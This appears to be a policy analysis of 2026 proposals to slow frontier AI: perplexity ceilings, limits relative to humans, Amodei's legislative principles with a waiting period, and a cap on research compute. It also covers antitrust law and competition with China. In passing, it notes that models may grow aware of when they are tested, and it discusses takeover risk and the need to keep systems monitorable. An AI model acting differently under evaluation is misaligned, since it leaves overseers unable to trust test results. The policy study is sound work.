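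The same problem may affect OpenAI's graph. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company moved to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary, and Zvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for it. If they don't, the later models look worse than they are, and the graph understates progress over the flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the test data is limited.

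That data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the results. Microsoft is an exception, because OpenAI allowed it to run the same test with the same tokeniser. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that two companies can share a test, although these two are long-standing partners.

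Under a ceiling, developers would also want worse scores on the test. A developer could keep L high on a test made of code by leaving much of the code out of pretraining, and teach the model to program afterwards. An agreed test would have to cover many kinds of text, and someone other than the developers would have to keep it secret.

Finally, L has a floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same fall removes a quarter. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, expects that near the floor "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". If he is right, successive ceilings set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large steps in capability.

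### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the idea more broadly. They want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to relax the limits over time, because people might be unable to control a system they could not begin to understand, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

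Altman and Brockman go further than most company policies, which let a developer build anything it can make safe. They would limit intelligence even if alignment succeeded, at least until people had more confidence in it. Earlier that month Altman had said that the need for people to stay in control should "ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he had also told the United Nations Security Council in September that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

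Altman and Brockman did not specify a number, an enforcer or a penalty. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it can't measure how far a model is ahead of people. People are worse at guessing the next token than fairly small language models, so by this measure AI passed humans years ago, when it could barely write a coherent page. A limit relative to people needs a task on which human and machine scores mean the same thing.

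The limits are also supposed to rise as human capabilities grow. If those include what people can do with AI tools, every better model would raise the limit on the next one, but if they include only what people can do unaided, the limit would hardly move for decades. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He did not say how society would decide, or what OpenAI would do if its next model was ready before then. OpenAI's 2023 text was more definite about institutions, as it called for an international inspectorate.

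### Amodei's principles for legislation

A few hours before Altman and Brockman published their post, Amodei had proposed that Congress put limits into law. His outline has five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine the most advanced models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
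- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A much more capable model may not help build its successors until a waiting period has passed.
- The pace of development depends on the progress of safeguards.

Most of this is a stricter, compulsory version of what leading developers already do. Zvi supports it but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied only the letter of the law, and the major developers already test their models before release. He adds that evaluators now inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

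The waiting period is the most original part. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend considerably. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). It would give people time to test the model and improve its safeguards.

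Suppose AI could design and train its own successor in a week. Without a wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next, a developer could go through 52 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to about five (365 / 67), and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would still allow 17. A wait would slow research far less if each generation took many months of mostly human work, as it did until recently, because researchers could carry on with the previous model.

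How well a wait works depends on what counts as a much more capable model. A developer could train a series of models, each slightly better than the one before, and claim that none of them qualified. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. It would also have to separate capability research from safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own trial, according to Freedom Bunker. A wait also would not limit progress from larger data centres or from people's own ideas.

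Amodei's last principle is the closest his outline comes to a ceiling. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would let the government block a model's training or use if the model's capabilities passed set thresholds and safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike a compute cap, which restricts the size of the training run, this limit depends on what a model can do, so it would also cover a model that gained dangerous skills with little compute.

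But capability tests are getting harder to trust. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity, but Zvi complains that it has not named a specific measure. Until somebody names one, the fifth principle, like Altman and Brockman's proposal, does not include a number.

### Capping the compute spent on research

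*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers, screen for misuse or do safety research. This limit would not require measuring capability. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on which data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. That includes training, experiments, preparing data and running internal AI agents that help with any of these. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the share of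 computing used for each category, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

| Use of computing power, in an invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |

Idle chips take up 7 per cent in both cases. Another 2 per cent initially goes to customer conversations that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count these as capability work, which brings the total for that work to 66 per cent.

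They recommend a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. By their rough estimate, this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent leaves a company with 1/4.4 of its research compute. If its total compute grows fivefold a year, the trend rate for frontier training runs, research compute returns to its old level after

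ln 4.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.92 years

or about 11 months, and stays that far behind the uncapped path. If total compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales, the lag is about 19 months. Progress itself would probably lag less than compute, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. On the other hand, AI agents that do research run on the same capped compute, so a company that relied on them heavily would lose labour as well as experiments.

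A cap on shares doesn't stop total compute from growing, and revenue from the extra customers would help pay for more chips. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable, such as an international treaty. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

The cap's main advantage is that it covers post-training and experiments, which a limit on L would miss. Its main weakness is that companies could cheat. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller version of the proposal, concedes that basic logging would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. A company could rent chips elsewhere or label capability work as safety work, perhaps without intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent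 with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting the permitted 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

### Checking the limits, and whether rivals may agree on them

| Proposal | What somebody has to measure | Who would check | Competition-law risk | Effect on foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity limit | Prediction error on a shared test | Not specified | High if rivals agree privately | None unless they join |
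| Limits relative to people | Not settled | Not specified | High if rivals agree privately | None unless they join |
| Amodei's principles | Capability thresholds, days waited | Government, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Low, since a law would impose them | None directly; he relies on export controls |
| Compute-share cap | Hours of chip use by purpose | Outside auditor | Low for one company acting alone | None unless they adopt it |

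An auditor could easily check the L of one model by running a short secret test. It is much harder to establish that the developer has no other model hidden in another data centre. Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every plan for slowing development therefore benefits from compute accounting, even if it limits something other than compute. This seems right, so their disclosures could be worth having even without their cap. The same records could show whether a developer had used a new model for research during Amodei's waiting period.

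Legal liability could make companies report the figures more honestly. Dean and Larsen want companies to put their disclosures first into the safety frameworks that California requires, and later into financial reports, where a false statement can be very costly. But liability may also discourage companies from publishing. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not published its log-perplexity. Zvi suggests securities law as one possible reason, because the newly listed company is in a "quiet period" until 14 December and investors could ask why the number was missing from its prospectus. According to Zvi, the prospectus says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

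An agreement between competitors to hold back their products raises a further legal problem. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court answered that the society could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

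A court might well treat AI developers differently from the carmakers, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public and the developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be sure it would, and a private promise not to train below an L of 0.70 is, on its face, a promise not to sell a better product. The legal risk is smaller if each company publishes its own figures and decides for itself, or if an open standards body sets the limit for documented technical reasons. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and they may jointly ask Congress for a law.

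Legislation removes most of the antitrust problem, since a company isn't conspiring with its competitors by obeying a statute. This is a practical advantage of Amodei's approach over OpenAI's. Altman has connected the discussion of perplexity with the White House Accord, whose signatories promised to develop common standards, but a voluntary accord does not exempt them from antitrust law.

### The argument that China would take the lead

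No American law or agreement among American companies would bind a Chinese developer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, so if only the United States delayed by a year, it could lose its lead. If the new leader were less careful, the world would be no safer and the United States would be weaker. President Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom.

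If a 60-day wait delayed each generation of models by the full 60 days, it would erase a seven-month lead within four generations. In practice, much of the work would continue during the wait, but the lead would still shrink unless something also slowed China.

Amodei accepts that America's lead over China matters and wants to protect it by other means. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access to data centres from there, guard model weights and algorithmic secrets, and take stronger measures against distillation. A longer lead would give American companies more room to be careful. But he also wants China to cooperate on safety, and cutting off its chips may make that harder. Export controls have also been evaded before, although rules on remote access are now tighter.

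Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further itself. Following is easier than leading because a follower can see which methods worked, so a slower American frontier might slow China too.

A more basic reply to the China objection is that it makes little difference which country builds a system first if nobody can control it. This persuades only people who think loss of control is fairly likely. Someone who mainly fears Chinese military power will accept more technical risk to stay ahead. The objection is therefore strong against a long American delay that restrains no one else, and much weaker against audits, embedded evaluators or a wait of a few weeks.

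The best answer would be an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the two sides had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. A hotline helps after an incident but doesn't restrict what either country may train. A limit on training would need inspections, which neither government has publicly offered to accept.

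### Congress, and the demands for more or less

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The article also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A ban avoids the problem of choosing a safe speed, but it still needs a test of which systems are too powerful to control, ideally one that works before anyone has built them.

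Amodei rejects a halt partly for fear of authoritarian states, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can, or how it would find out that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included every relevant developer. If someone would still oppose that pause, their objection isn't really about China. Amodei's remarks about medicine and poverty suggest that he might oppose it, since a worldwide halt would also delay AI's benefits in those areas.

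Opponents of any slowdown give more weight to that drawback and to the danger of giving officials control over the technology. Google's behaviour suggests that a voluntary limit would be hard to achieve. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI products there, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google has continued to release models since.

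The measures closest to passing in Congress concern exports. Amodei has endorsed the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the annual defence bill, none of which limits what an American company may build. His own proposal is an outline of five principles rather than a bill. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. He disagrees on both points with those who want one national rule to replace state laws.

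Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which may make stricter legislation more likely. A bill would still need a two-thirds majority in both houses or the signature of Trump, who has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress in AI.
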